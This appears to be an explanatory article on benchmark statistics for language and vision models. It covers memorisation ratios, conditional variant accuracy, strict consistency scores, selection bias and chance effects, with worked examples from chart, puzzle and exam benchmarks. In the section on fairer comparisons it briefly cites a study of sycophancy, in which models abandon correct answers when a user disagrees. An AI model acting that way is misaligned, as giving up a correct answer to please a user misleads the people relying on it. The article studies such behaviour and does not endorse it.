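Probabilities can show changes that a yes/no answer hides. Lan and colleagues measured how likely the models were to begin their answer with "yes". The average probability fell from 93% for the original pictures to 60% after the swap, and the preference for "yes" over "no" weakened in 87% of cases. So in many answers that look stale, the model did respond to the new evidence, but not strongly enough to change "yes" to "no". With a blank picture the average was 47%, so a general habit of saying "yes" is unlikely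 to fully explain the 60% after the swap.

One way to get a third response is to add an "unknown" option, which Lan and colleagues tried with blank, partly blacked-out and noisy pictures, though not with swapped objects. When random noise made up 75% of the picture, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%, but LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B never chose it. The option helps only with models that use it. "Unknown" answers also need their own label, because the formal definitions would count them as noisy updates whenever the picture contains a clear answer, even though declining to answer is quite different from naming another wrong object.

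### The older split, and what the memorisation ratio leaves out

Longpre and colleagues sorted answers in much the same way in 2021. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, then divided its answers from the edited passage into three groups. An answer was "substitute" if it matched the new answer in the passage, "original" if it matched the old one, and "other" if it matched neither. When the edit changes the correct answer, these groups correspond to correct updates, stale predictions and noisy updates, respectively.

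They also made edits that didn't change the correct answer, such as replacing "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", and counted either name as correct. Even so, at least 15% of the answers fell into the "other" group. They read 40 of those and found that 16 were the original answer in different words, so exact matching had made the model look less stable than it was.

To summarise how much a model relied on memory, Longpre and colleagues defined the memorisation ratio:

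M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of original answers and p_s is the share of substitute answers. If a model gives the old answer 20% of the time and the new one 60% of the time, the ratio is 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%. In the newer terms, the ratio is SP / (SP + CU) when every gold answer has changed.

The ratio leaves out the remaining 20% of answers. This is reasonable for measuring which of two sources a model follows when it follows one of them, but misleading as a measure of how well the model handles new evidence. A model that gives the old answer 5% of the time, the new one 5% and something else 90% has a ratio of 50%, the same as a model that gives the old and new answers half the time each.

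Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) show in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* that this happens in practice. They repeated the experiment with a system that can read many passages at once, and varied how many it received in training and in testing. The "other" column in this table is 100% minus the first two shares.

| System | Original answer | Substitute answer | Other | Memorisation ratio |
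|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, one passage | 17% | 47% | 36% | 27% |
| Trained on 100 passages, tested with 1 | 1.1% | 71.3% | 27.6% | 1.5% |
| Trained on 50 passages, tested with 50 | 1.1% | 50.4% | 48.5% | 2.1% |

The last two systems have almost the same ratio, and both repeated the original answer 1.1% of the time, but one gave the new answer in 71% of cases and the other in 50%. The ratios alone don't show this difference of 21 percentage points in correct updates. The comparison is rough, because each system was tested on the questions it had first answered correctly, and some of the "other" answers may be rewordings.

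Chen and colleagues used the same ratio but criticised the earlier experiment. When a system is trained with a single retrieved passage, that passage contains the correct answer only about half the time, so the system may learn not to depend on it. When they trained and tested with 100 passages, the passages contained the answer 89% of the time and the ratio was only 3.6%. The high ratio in the earlier work therefore seems to result largely from how the system was trained, and it would be wrong to treat it as typical of systems that look up documents.

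*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the measure itself because one number for a whole model doesn't show which subjects the model tends to keep its learned answers on, or which passages change its answers. The tests behind the number also use only passages that contradict what the model has learned.

Du and colleagues propose measuring how far a passage shifts the probabilities of all the possible answers, instead of recording only whether the top answer changed. They found that a low memorisation ratio can go with either a large or a small shift. A change of answer may take only a small shift if the model was barely confident in its first answer, but it takes a large one if the model was nearly certain.

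The ratio's denominator is easy to overlook. The paper itself describes the ratio as the proportion of conflicting examples on which a model keeps its answer from memory. Read literally, that would be 17% for the first system in the table, but the formula gives 27%.

Later work doesn't always start from a correct answer. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) first records what a model answers without any document, then keeps the questions where that answer conflicts with a real document. For one set of 12,836 questions, this left 6,916 for Llama2-7B and 4,996 for Mixtral-8x7B. The model's first answer is usually wrong in these cases, so repeating it means failing to correct a mistake, whereas a stale prediction repeats an answer that used to be right. The two rates shouldn't be presented as if they measured the same thing.

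The simplest safeguard when using the ratio is to publish the shares that go into it. *ConflictBank* (2024), a benchmark of contradictory evidence, measures how often models give the original answer and how often they give the new one, as well as the ratio. From the two shares, readers can work out how often models gave neither answer.

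## Scoring only the questions the model first got right

A wrong answer to a variant says little about how a model handles new evidence if the model could not read the original either, which is why conditional variant accuracy (CVA) leaves out the families whose original it missed. Jiang and colleagues report CVA alongside three simpler measures:

- Original accuracy (OA) = correct answers to originals / all originals
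- Variant accuracy (VA) = correct answers to variants / all variants
- Relative variant change (RVC) = 100 × (VA − OA) / OA
- CVA = correct answers to variants / all variants, counting only families whose original the model got right

A fall from 0.80 on the originals to 0.60 on the variants is an RVC of −25%. The first three measures compare the overall score on the originals with the overall score on the variants. Only CVA takes into account which original each variant belongs to.

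### Gains that hide losses

GPT-4.1 mini scored higher on the CharXiv variants (0.476) than on the originals (0.412), an RVC of +15.6%. But its CVA was 0.698, so it got 30% of the variants wrong in families whose original it had answered correctly.

To see how both can be true, split the variants into two groups. Every family has ten variants, so a share OA of all variants belongs to families whose original the model got right, and the model's accuracy on those is CVA. The remaining share, 1 − OA, belongs to families whose original it missed. If M is its accuracy on that second group, then:

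VA = OA × CVA + (1 − OA) × M

Rearranging gives M for GPT-4.1 mini:

M = (0.476 − 0.412 × 0.698) / (1 − 0.412) ≈ 0.32

The model answered about a third of the variants correctly in families where it had got the original wrong. CharXiv has 148 families and therefore 1,480 variants, so the published rates imply these counts:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right (61 families) | 426 | 184 | 610 |
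| Original wrong (87 families) | 279 | 591 | 870 |

If the model had repeated its success or failure on each original, it would have got 610 variants right. It got 184 of those wrong but 279 others right, for a total of 705. The difference between OA and VA reflects only the net gain of 95, so it doesn't show the 184 failed updates.

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), which tests how the presentation of a question affects a model's answers, uses the same subtraction, with the change in accuracy equal to the gains minus the losses. It also warns that the loss rate depends on the denominator. The 184 losses are 12% of all variants but 30% of those in families where the model began with a correct answer. Both percentages are valid, but they measure different things and should be labeled differently.

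The same cancellation occurs with much newer models. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave models 1,700 multiple-choice questions, then reversed the order of the options, which doesn't affect which option is correct. GPT-6.1-sol changed its choice on 170 questions. It lost 56 correct answers, gained 62, and switched between wrong options on the other 52. Its score rose by only six questions, about a third of a percentage point.

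In the chart example, some of the gains probably came from redrawing the charts. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on CharXiv rose from 0.412 to 0.622 when the charts were redrawn with their data unchanged. Its accuracy on the variants was 0.476, which is 15.6% higher than the first score but 23% lower than the second.

Jiang and colleagues recomputed both measures for all 15 models using the reconstruction instead of the original. On CharXiv, average RVC fell from +1.1% to −6.1%, while average CVA rose only from 0.625 to 0.637. RVC is more sensitive because it subtracts the baseline score directly, whereas CVA uses the baseline only to decide which families to count.

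### Results on the three chart benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues tested nine proprietary models and six open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The figures below are averages for each group.

| Benchmark | Models | OA | VA | RVC | CVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Proprietary | 0.916 | 0.886 | −3.3% | 0.929 |
| ChartQA | Open | 0.831 | 0.784 | −5.9% | 0.851 |
| CharXiv | Proprietary | 0.592 | 0.616 | +3.8% | 0.726 |
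| CharXiv | Open | 0.352 | 0.346 | −3.1% | 0.473 |
| ChartMuseum | Proprietary | 0.567 | 0.447 | −20.6% | 0.579 |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 0.275 | 0.235 | −14.5% | 0.410 |

On the conventional charts of ChartQA, a model that could read the original could usually read the variants too. On ChartMuseum, even the best model by this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a CVA of only 0.649, so it failed on more than a third of the variants after a correct original. (The scores also depend heavily on the kind of question.)

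The two measures disagree most on CharXiv. Seven of the nine proprietary models did better on the variants than on the originals, although none of those gains was statistically significant. Yet as a group they missed more than a quarter of the variants in families where they had answered the original correctly. Anyone looking only at OA and VA would conclude that changing the data did not hurt accuracy.

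RVC can also make a weaker model look more robust than a stronger one. On ChartMuseum it was −13.7% for LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, and −27.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet on variants of questions they had first got right, LLaVA-OneVision failed 65% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37%. The rankings differ because RVC also counts correct answers on variants of questions the model first got wrong. LLaVA-OneVision had got only 27 of the 142 originals right. It failed on about 176 of the 270 variants in those families, but offset most of that loss with 139 correct answers in the other 115 families. Gemini 2.5 Pro had got 104 originals right, so it could gain only in the other 38 families. It failed on about 385 of 1,040 variants and gained 96.

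The study appeared in May 2026, and the newest models it tested were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may well do better, but nobody appears to have published CVA results for them. GPT-5.4 had the highest CVA on both ChartQA (0.952) and CharXiv (0.848), while GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 0.905 and 0.544. The table is therefore better evidence that the measure is informative than of what the best models can do now.

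### The consistency ratio and the memorisation score

Xie and colleagues had already used the same condition in 2024 for their Knights and Knaves puzzles. Their consistency ratio (CR) is the number of puzzles a model solves both before and after an edit, divided by the number it solved before. They multiply its complement by accuracy on the unedited puzzles (Acc) to get what they call the Local Inconsistency-based Memorization Score, or LiMem:

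LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

If a model solves 80 out of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those after an edit, CR is 60/80 = 0.75 and LiMem is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. With one variant per puzzle, CR is the same as CVA. LiMem is the share of all puzzles that the model solved before the edit but not after, so it corresponds to the 12% for GPT-4.1 mini rather than the 30%.

LiMem counts only puzzles the model first solved, so it is zero for a model that solves none, as well as for one that solves every version of every puzzle. Xie and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a sign of reasoning only when accuracy is high. A high score is easier to interpret, but it counts a puzzle as memorised whenever the model solves the original and fails a changed version, which can also happen by chance.

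The test of LiMem used two models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o mini, trained on puzzles with known solutions. Most puzzle sizes had 1,000 training puzzles. LiMem was about 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles, so for around half of them, a model could solve the version it had trained on but not an edited one.

Two other results make it harder to read this as pure memorisation. As Llama3-8B's training continued, LiMem rose, while the share of solved puzzles that the model failed after an edit fell. Both can happen because the model was solving more puzzles overall. Suppose it first solves 20 puzzles out of 100 and fails 18 of those after an edit, then later solves 90 and fails 54. LiMem triples from 0.18 to 0.54, but the failure rate among solved puzzles falls from 90% to 60%.

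The models also improved on puzzles they had never seen. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models were memorising and learning to reason at the same time. The rise in LiMem alone would not have shown that they were learning to reason.

When a model gets nearly every original right, conditioning makes little difference, because the second term in the formula for VA almost vanishes as OA approaches 1, leaving VA and CVA nearly equal. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles, which they solved almost perfectly, and on 149 altered versions, on which they did significantly worse than people. Because the models missed so few of the originals, plain accuracy on the altered puzzles is enough. Conditioning is most useful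 on benchmarks like CharXiv and ChartMuseum, where models miss many of the originals.

### Right on average, or right every time

CVA gives partial credit, so a model that gets seven of a family's ten variants right scores 0.7 on that family. An average of 0.7 across families could mean that the model got every variant right in 70% of the families and none in the rest, or that it got seven out of ten right in every family.

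*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) raises this problem for multiple-choice questions with reordered options. It proposes a stricter score called worst accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers every version correctly.

Jiang and colleagues do not report a strict score, but readers can calculate one for five models on ChartMuseum. For each model, they give the number of families in which the model got the original right and at least one variant wrong. In the remaining families with a correct original, the model got all ten variants right.

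| Model | Originals right | CVA | Families with all ten variants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 0.634 | 19 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69 | 0.600 | 8 (12%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75 | 0.584 | 8 (11%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 72 | 0.533 | 7 (10%) |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 0.447 | 2 (4%) |

GPT-5.4 got nearly two-thirds of the variants right but only a fifth of the families completely right. That is still far more than the one family in about 100 we would expect if each variant independently had a 63.4% chance of a correct answer. So GPT-5.4 seems to be reliable on a minority of these charts and inconsistent on many of the others, which its CVA alone doesn't show.

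The drawback of a strict score is that it depends on the number of variants. Each new variant is another chance to fail, so the score can fall or stay the same but never rise. Song and colleagues use a strict measure called retention:

R_t = questions right in all of the first t versions / questions right in the first version

They presented each question with its options in eight orders. The models they tested included two versions of Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each option instead of writing out an answer. Each version's accuracy varied by less than two percentage points between orders, but of the questions each first got right, it got 27% to 28% wrong in at least one of the other seven orders. One version got 11 questions wrong for the first time in the eighth order, and the other got eight.

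A strict score based on ten variants therefore shouldn't be compared with one based on two. CVA is better for comparing benchmarks, because adding more variants of the same kind makes it more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. The strict score suits someone who will rely on the same chart every month and cannot tolerate one bad reading.

### Each model is scored on different families

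The drawback of conditioning is that a model's own answers determine which families are scored. LLaVA-OneVision's CVA on ChartMuseum is based on 27 families and Gemini 2.5 Pro's on 104. One family can change LLaVA-OneVision's CVA by 3.7 percentage points, even before allowing for random variation between runs.

The two sets also differ in difficulty. A weak model tends to get only the easier originals right, and the variants of an easy chart are probably easier too. A strong model is also scored on the hard families, where it is more likely to get a variant wrong.

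Here is an invented example with 60 easy families and 40 hard ones:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Originals right | All 60 easy, none of the hard | All 100 |
| Accuracy on easy variants | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy on hard variants | 10% | 55% |
| VA | 52% | 76% |
| CVA | 80% | 76% |

The stronger model is better on both kinds of chart, but it has the lower CVA because its score includes the hard families and the weaker model's score doesn't.

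The real results may show a milder version of this. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, have the same CVA on ChartMuseum, 0.533, but GPT-4.1 got 72 originals right and Qwen3-VL-8B got 54. If the larger set is harder, GPT-4.1 is probably better at updating than Qwen3-VL-8B. For the same reason, the CVA gap between proprietary and open models is more likely too small than too large.

The average score also depends on how the models are weighted. Jiang and colleagues weight each model equally and get an average CVA of 0.512 on ChartMuseum. Pooling the variants from all 15 models would give about 0.55, because the stronger models would contribute more families.

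Song and colleagues provide good evidence that the choice of questions can create an apparent difference between models. When each model was scored on the questions it had first answered correctly, retention was 72% to 73% for the two versions of Jev and 64% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. But Jev was less accurate, so the questions it first got right were probably easier. The difference disappeared on the 487 questions that all eight models had first answered correctly, where retention was 84% to 85% for Jev and 85% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

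Their results also show that retention falls as questions get harder. Among questions with ten options, the Jev models lost 16% to 20% of their initially correct answers on easy questions, 28% on medium ones and 50% to 53% on hard ones. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found a related pattern with small changes to French text. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the model had originally given its top two options similar probabilities. These figures don't apply directly to charts, because reordered options and reworded text are easier to handle than new data, but retention is likely to be lower on harder questions there too.

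Memorisation can also make the sets differ. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measured it by giving nine models the first 40% of the words in well-known riddles and checking how closely their continuations matched the real text. More memorisation went with higher accuracy on the genuine riddles (the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high for each standard deviation) and lower accuracy on altered riddles with different answers (0.76 times). Memorised questions are thus more likely to enter a model's set, and the model is more likely to get their altered versions wrong. This helps expose memorisation, but it also means that if two models read charts equally well, the one that has seen more of the benchmark could have the lower CVA.

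### Making the comparison fairer

The most direct remedy is to compare models only on families whose original question they all answered correctly, as Song and colleagues did, but few questions remain when there are many models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often models abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees. To compare their 49 models fairly, they looked for questions that all of them had answered correctly. Only 1,032 of 14,042 (7.3%) qualified, and those were skewed towards simpler factual questions.

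The shared set can be no larger than the set of questions the weakest model got right. One of the 49 models got only 27.9% right, so the shared set could include at most that share of the questions. On ChartMuseum, any comparison that includes LLaVA-OneVision can use at most 27 families. Comparing two models at a time keeps more of the data. GPT-5.4 got 100 of the 142 originals right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 104, so both must have gotten at least 62 of the same originals right.

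Even with a shared set, the comparison covers only the families in that set. Two models may do equally well on easy charts that both can read and very differently on harder ones, so a tie on the shared set is weak evidence of equal ability.

Researchers can also group families by difficulty and compare models within each group. Some benchmarks include difficulty labels. For others, researchers could use the share of other models that answered the original question correctly. The gap between a model's top two probabilities is a finer measure when available, but it reflects how sure that model was, and two models can be equally sure about questions of very different difficulty. Grouping keeps more families than using a shared set, though a weak model may have too few hard families left to give a useful score.

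Reporting OA and VA beside CVA takes no extra work and should be standard. A CVA of 0.35 is based on 19% of the questions if the model's OA is 0.19, but on 70% of them if its OA is 0.70. With all three figures, readers can also use the formula above to calculate the model's accuracy on variants of the originals it missed.

Reporting counts is better still. *Correct Choices, Failed Sequences* (2026) gives models the same items in two answer formats and reports four counts beside each conditional rate. Of 384 maths items, the model StartLux answered 8 correctly in both formats, 227 only in the first, 1 only in the second, and 148 in neither. Its conditional rate is therefore 8 out of the 235 it got right in the first format, or 3.4%. With the counts, readers can see how many items the rate is based on and that only one gain offsets the 227 losses.

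For a chart benchmark, the equivalent is the two-by-two table given above for GPT-4.1 mini. Readers can use it to calculate OA, VA, RVC and CVA. The table doesn't show which families the model got right, so researchers who want others to compare new models on a shared set also need to publish the result for each family.

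## Separating failed generalisation from chance

After answering a CharXiv original correctly, GPT-4.1 mini got 30% of the variants wrong. This figure can't be read as its rate of failed generalisation, because some of its correct answers to the originals were probably lucky and some of its wrong answers to the variants were probably slips it would not repeat. Failed generalisation means that a model reliably solves the original and reliably fails the variant, and one answer to each chart is not enough to establish that either result is reliable.

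### The CVA that chance alone would produce

Suppose a model has some probability *p* of answering a question correctly on any try, and every variant is exactly as hard as its original. This model generalises perfectly, because new data doesn't change its accuracy, but its CVA will still be below 1.

The chance of getting both the original and a given variant right is *p* × *p*. CVA counts only the variants whose original was right, so in a large test it comes to:

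Expected CVA = E[p²] / E[p]

Here E means the average over all questions. E[p] is the model's expected OA, and the variance of *p* is E[p²] − E[p]², which gives a more useful form:

Expected CVA = OA + Var(p) / OA

In a test of 100 questions, a model might have a 90% chance of success on half of them and a 30% chance on the other half.

| | Easier half | Harder half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 50 | 100 |
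| Originals right | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Of those, a variant also right | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 |

OA and VA are both 0.60, but CVA is 45/60 = 0.75. So 15 of those 60 variants look like failed updates, even though the new data caused no errors.

Guessing has the same effect. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will get about 55 right, 15 of them by luck. On the variants, it gets the 40 right again but only about 4 of the 15, so its CVA is about 0.80.

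With chance alone, CVA would be 1 only if the model were certain to be right or certain to be wrong on each question. If every question had the same *p*, CVA would equal OA. Real models fall between these two cases, and a single run doesn't show where.

There is a rough way to estimate it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on mathematics and coding benchmarks the spread of *p* across questions closely follows a U-shaped curve, the Beta distribution with parameters OA and 1 − OA. Most questions are near 0 or near 1, with fewer in the middle. The variance of this curve is OA × (1 − OA) / 2, and putting that into the formula gives a simple rule:

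Expected CVA = (1 + OA) / 2

Wang doesn't discuss CVA, and the curve may fit chart questions less well. The rule is only a first check on a published score. This is how it compares with the group averages for the chart benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Models | OA | CVA expected from chance | Actual CVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Proprietary | 0.916 | 0.958 | 0.929 |
| ChartQA | Open | 0.831 | 0.916 | 0.851 |
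| CharXiv | Proprietary | 0.592 | 0.796 | 0.726 |
| CharXiv | Open | 0.352 | 0.676 | 0.473 |
| ChartMuseum | Proprietary | 0.567 | 0.784 | 0.579 |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 0.275 | 0.638 | 0.410 |

Every actual figure is below the chance figure, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation. But the actual figures are much closer to the chance figures than to 1. For the proprietary models on CharXiv, CVA is 27 points below 1 and 7 points below the chance figure.

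GPT-4.1 mini had an OA of 0.412 on CharXiv, so the rule predicts a CVA of 0.706, close to the actual 0.698. The 30% error rate is therefore about what an equally accurate model would show if its answers merely varied from try to try. This doesn't fully rule out failed generalisation, because the redrawn CharXiv charts were much easier for GPT-4.1 mini to read than the originals, which should have raised its CVA.

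### Why accuracy falls after a good result

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Some of a model's right answers are due to good luck and some of its wrong answers to bad luck, and neither carries over to the next try. In the 100-question example, accuracy falls from 100% to 75% on the 60 families whose original question the model got right, and rises from 0% to 37.5% on the other 40. The model loses 15 correct answers and gains 15, so the total stays at 60.

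Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a pattern of this kind when comparing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. He gave both models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, and looked for questions whose accuracy had changed by more than sampling noise would explain. Among the questions that Llama 3 had seldom got right, accuracy rose on 163 and fell on none. Among those it had nearly always got right, accuracy fell on 105 and rose on none.

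Cacioli attributes only part of this to regression. Llama 3.1 declined in physics and improved in law, while a newer Qwen model did the reverse. Regression doesn't depend on subject matter, so it can't explain that difference.

Comparing accuracy on the originals (OA) with accuracy on the variants (VA) avoids the selection problem, because both figures include every family, whether or not the model got the original right. Averaged over all 15 models, accuracy on ChartMuseum fell from 0.450 on the originals to 0.362 on the variants, a drop that selection cannot have produced.

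This comparison is weak because gains and losses cancel out, as the CharXiv results showed. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) show that the total can stay steady despite large gains and losses, even in fairly recent models. They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of ordinary benchmark questions and asked each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it, mostly with the models' reasoning modes off.

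GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exam questions fell by 2.1 points. It fell by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions but improved on others. Mistral-Large-3's accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell by 3.0 points overall and by 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions.

The worst tenth of any noisy set of results will look bad. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues resampled the runs without gibberish to estimate how large the drop would appear if the gibberish had no effect, then subtracted that amount. The figures above include this correction. As a further check, they used one set of runs to pick out the worst-affected questions and another to measure them.

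Using separate runs can change a conclusion considerably. In the same study, adding the gibberish seemed to change a model's answers most on the questions it was least sure about. This correlation looked strong when the same runs supplied both measurements, but it was a modest 0.21 with separate runs.

The same remedy works for CVA. Evaluators can use one run of the originals to select the families and a second run to measure how often the model solves those originals again. This repeat accuracy is a fairer target for CVA than 1. If a model's repeat accuracy is 0.75 and its CVA is 0.60, chance accounts for 25 points of the 40-point shortfall, and the other 15 need another explanation.

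### What the redrawn charts add

Most of the models in the chart study have no second run, so the closest substitute is the reconstruction, which redraws the original chart with the same data. Jiang and colleagues published how often the 15 models, taken together, got each original and its reconstruction right. The table below uses those counts to show how often a model that solved the original also solved the redrawn chart, and compares this rate with CVA pooled over the same models. The study does not report these figures, which are calculated from its published tables.

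| Benchmark | Originals right | Reconstruction also right | Accuracy on the reconstruction | Pooled CVA | Share of CVA's shortfall from 1 that appears with unchanged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 1,985 | 1,894 | 0.954 | 0.902 | 47% |
| CharXiv | 1,102 | 910 | 0.826 | 0.670 | 53% |
| ChartMuseum | 959 | 744 | 0.776 | 0.551 | 50% |

On all three benchmarks, about half of the shortfall appears even when the data haven't changed. On ChartMuseum, a model that had just solved a chart failed the redrawn version 22% of the time.

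The rule based on Wang's curve, pooled in the same way, gives similar predictions: 0.943 for ChartQA, 0.772 for CharXiv and 0.759 for ChartMuseum. Two quite different methods therefore indicate that a CVA near 1 was unrealistic to expect on the two harder benchmarks.

A reconstruction differs from a pure repeat run because redrawing can make a chart easier or harder to read, and the answer code may disagree with the benchmark's published answer. On ChartMuseum, the models lost 215 correct answers when the charts were redrawn and gained 213. Chance would produce such an even exchange, though redrawing could also have helped some charts and harmed others equally. On CharXiv, the models lost 192 and gained 289, so redrawing made those charts easier overall. In a pure repeat run, accuracy after a correct answer on the original chart might have been lower than 0.826, and chance would then explain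 even more of the CharXiv shortfall.

The other half of the shortfall isn't all failed generalisation either. If *q* is the model's chance of solving a variant, which may now differ from its chance *p* on the original, the formula becomes:

Expected CVA = VA + Cov(p, q) / OA

The covariance term measures how closely success on the variants follows success on the originals. CVA can therefore fall because the variants are harder on average, or because they are hard in different families from the originals.

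On ChartMuseum, the gap between 0.776 and 0.551 is 22.5 points. Lower accuracy across all families, including those whose original the models got wrong, accounts for 8.7 points, and a weaker link between the two results accounts for the other 13.8. On CharXiv, lower overall accuracy accounts for only 3.2 points of the 15.5-point gap.

Failed generalisation would produce a weak link, but so would new data that made some charts harder and others easier at random. Telling these two explanations apart requires more than one answer to each variant.

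### What the repeat runs show

Jiang and colleagues repeated part of their test by having five GPT models answer every ChartMuseum original and all ten of its variants two more times. The first run had 321 cases in which a model got the original right and at least one variant wrong. They counted a case as reproduced if the model got the original right in all three runs and at least one variant wrong in each run. Of the 321 cases, 216 (67.3%) met this criterion, and the rate for individual models ranged from 53% for GPT-4o to 77% for GPT-5.4.

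That sounds like good evidence of a consistent weakness, but the wrong variant could be a different one each time. Imagine a model that gets each original right 90% of the time and makes random errors on 20% of variants, with no variant harder than any other. Its chance of at least one error among ten variants is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. After a first failure, the chance that both later runs also qualify is:

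0.90² × 0.89² ≈ 0.65

A model with no consistent failures would thus reproduce about 65% of its cases, close to the observed 67%. The criterion is even easier to meet when errors are more common. GPT-5.4 got 37% of its variants wrong after a correct original, and at that rate almost every run of ten would contain a mistake by chance. The criterion then in effect tests only whether the model solves the original twice more.

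A stricter criterion would require the model to get the *same* variant wrong in all three runs. For the imaginary model, the chance of this happening on any one variant is 0.2³, or 0.8%. With ten variants, and with the original still having to be right each time, about 7% of its cases would meet the criterion. If 50% or 60% of a real model's cases met it, random errors of this kind would not explain the result well. Applying this criterion requires no new runs.

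The repeat runs support the averages. VA was below OA for all five models in all three runs. For GPT-5.4, VA averaged 0.558 with a standard deviation of 0.006. CVA varied more, averaging 0.667, compared with 0.634 in the first run, with a standard deviation of 0.029. One likely reason is that CVA is calculated on a different set of families whenever the model gets a different set of originals right.

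Asking each question several times also changes which questions seem to have failed. When Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 using one answer per question at temperature zero, 329 questions changed between right and wrong. With ten samples per question, 83 of those (25%) showed no reliable change. Of the 425 questions that did change reliably across the ten samples, 179 (42%) showed no change in the single-answer comparison.

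Cacioli estimates that three samples per question are enough for a reliability of 0.90. That is promising for a whole benchmark, but the estimate depends partly on the many questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. Three samples are much less informative about a question that a model answers inconsistently. A model with a 50% chance of answering a variant correctly will get it wrong three times in a row one time in eight.

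Zou and colleagues came closer to testing the same variant repeatedly by having four models answer 501 of their maths questions five times at temperature zero. The models' repetition consistency, which is how often the repeated answers matched the first one, was 92.5% for Gemini Pro 1.5, 94.1% for GPT-4o, 98.9% for Qwen2-VL-72B and 99.0% for InternVL2-76B. Yet GPT-4o's average accuracy was 63.7%, while it got all ten versions of a question right for only 34.7% of the questions. Variation between identical runs seems too small to explain that gap.

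Zou and colleagues then looked for questions that a model could solve in some variants but not in others, where it gave the same wrong answer in all five or ten repeats. GPT-4o did this on 21.8% of the 501 questions, Gemini on 18.4%, InternVL2 on 28.3% and Qwen2-VL on 29.9%. This is much better evidence of failed generalisation than the 216 recurring chart failures, because it concerns particular variants.

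Repeating a question at temperature zero can make a near miss look like a firm mistake. A model that assigns the wrong answer a 51% probability and the right one 49% will nearly always give the wrong one, though a tiny change to the picture might have tipped it the other way. Repeats at the temperature people normally use would distinguish the two cases.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined repeats and variants for newer models. Its benchmark has 136 families of four prompts, all easy for people, and each model answered every prompt six times. If a model got *c* of its six answers to a prompt right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Multiplying the chances for the four prompts gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

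The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and averaged 85.8% on the 16-answer measure. If a model were 97% accurate on every prompt and its errors were independent, it would score only 61% on that measure. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain prompts that the models fail repeatedly. But some of those prompts may belong to families that are hard throughout. A family would show failed generalisation only if a model reliably solved some of its prompts and reliably failed others.

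### When any change to the input changes the answer

Asking a model the same question twice measures only the randomness in its output. A variant of the question also changes the input, and some models change their answers when anything in the input changes.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, distinguish failed generalisation from chance with two terms from psychological testing. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between different versions of it. They offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller sure payment, and estimated the payment at which each model would switch.

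Claude Opus 5's switching point had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens when the prompt stayed the same. It moved by 0.95 tokens when the two options swapped places, and by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the choices appeared together or separately. These differences are only roughly comparable to a standard deviation. GPT-5.6 Sol's switching point hardly moved in any of these tests, possibly because newer models tend to treat the choice as an expected-value calculation. There is no such simple procedure for reading a crowded chart.

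Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* that a model's sensitivity to any change can easily be mistaken for sensitivity to a particular change. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase comparison, the first result would have looked like gender bias.

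Repeat runs would not have been enough to catch this. In a related test on decisions about patient care, Yang and colleagues sampled each prompt ten times. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than resampling the same prompt. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect no longer stood out when compared with the effect of paraphrasing.

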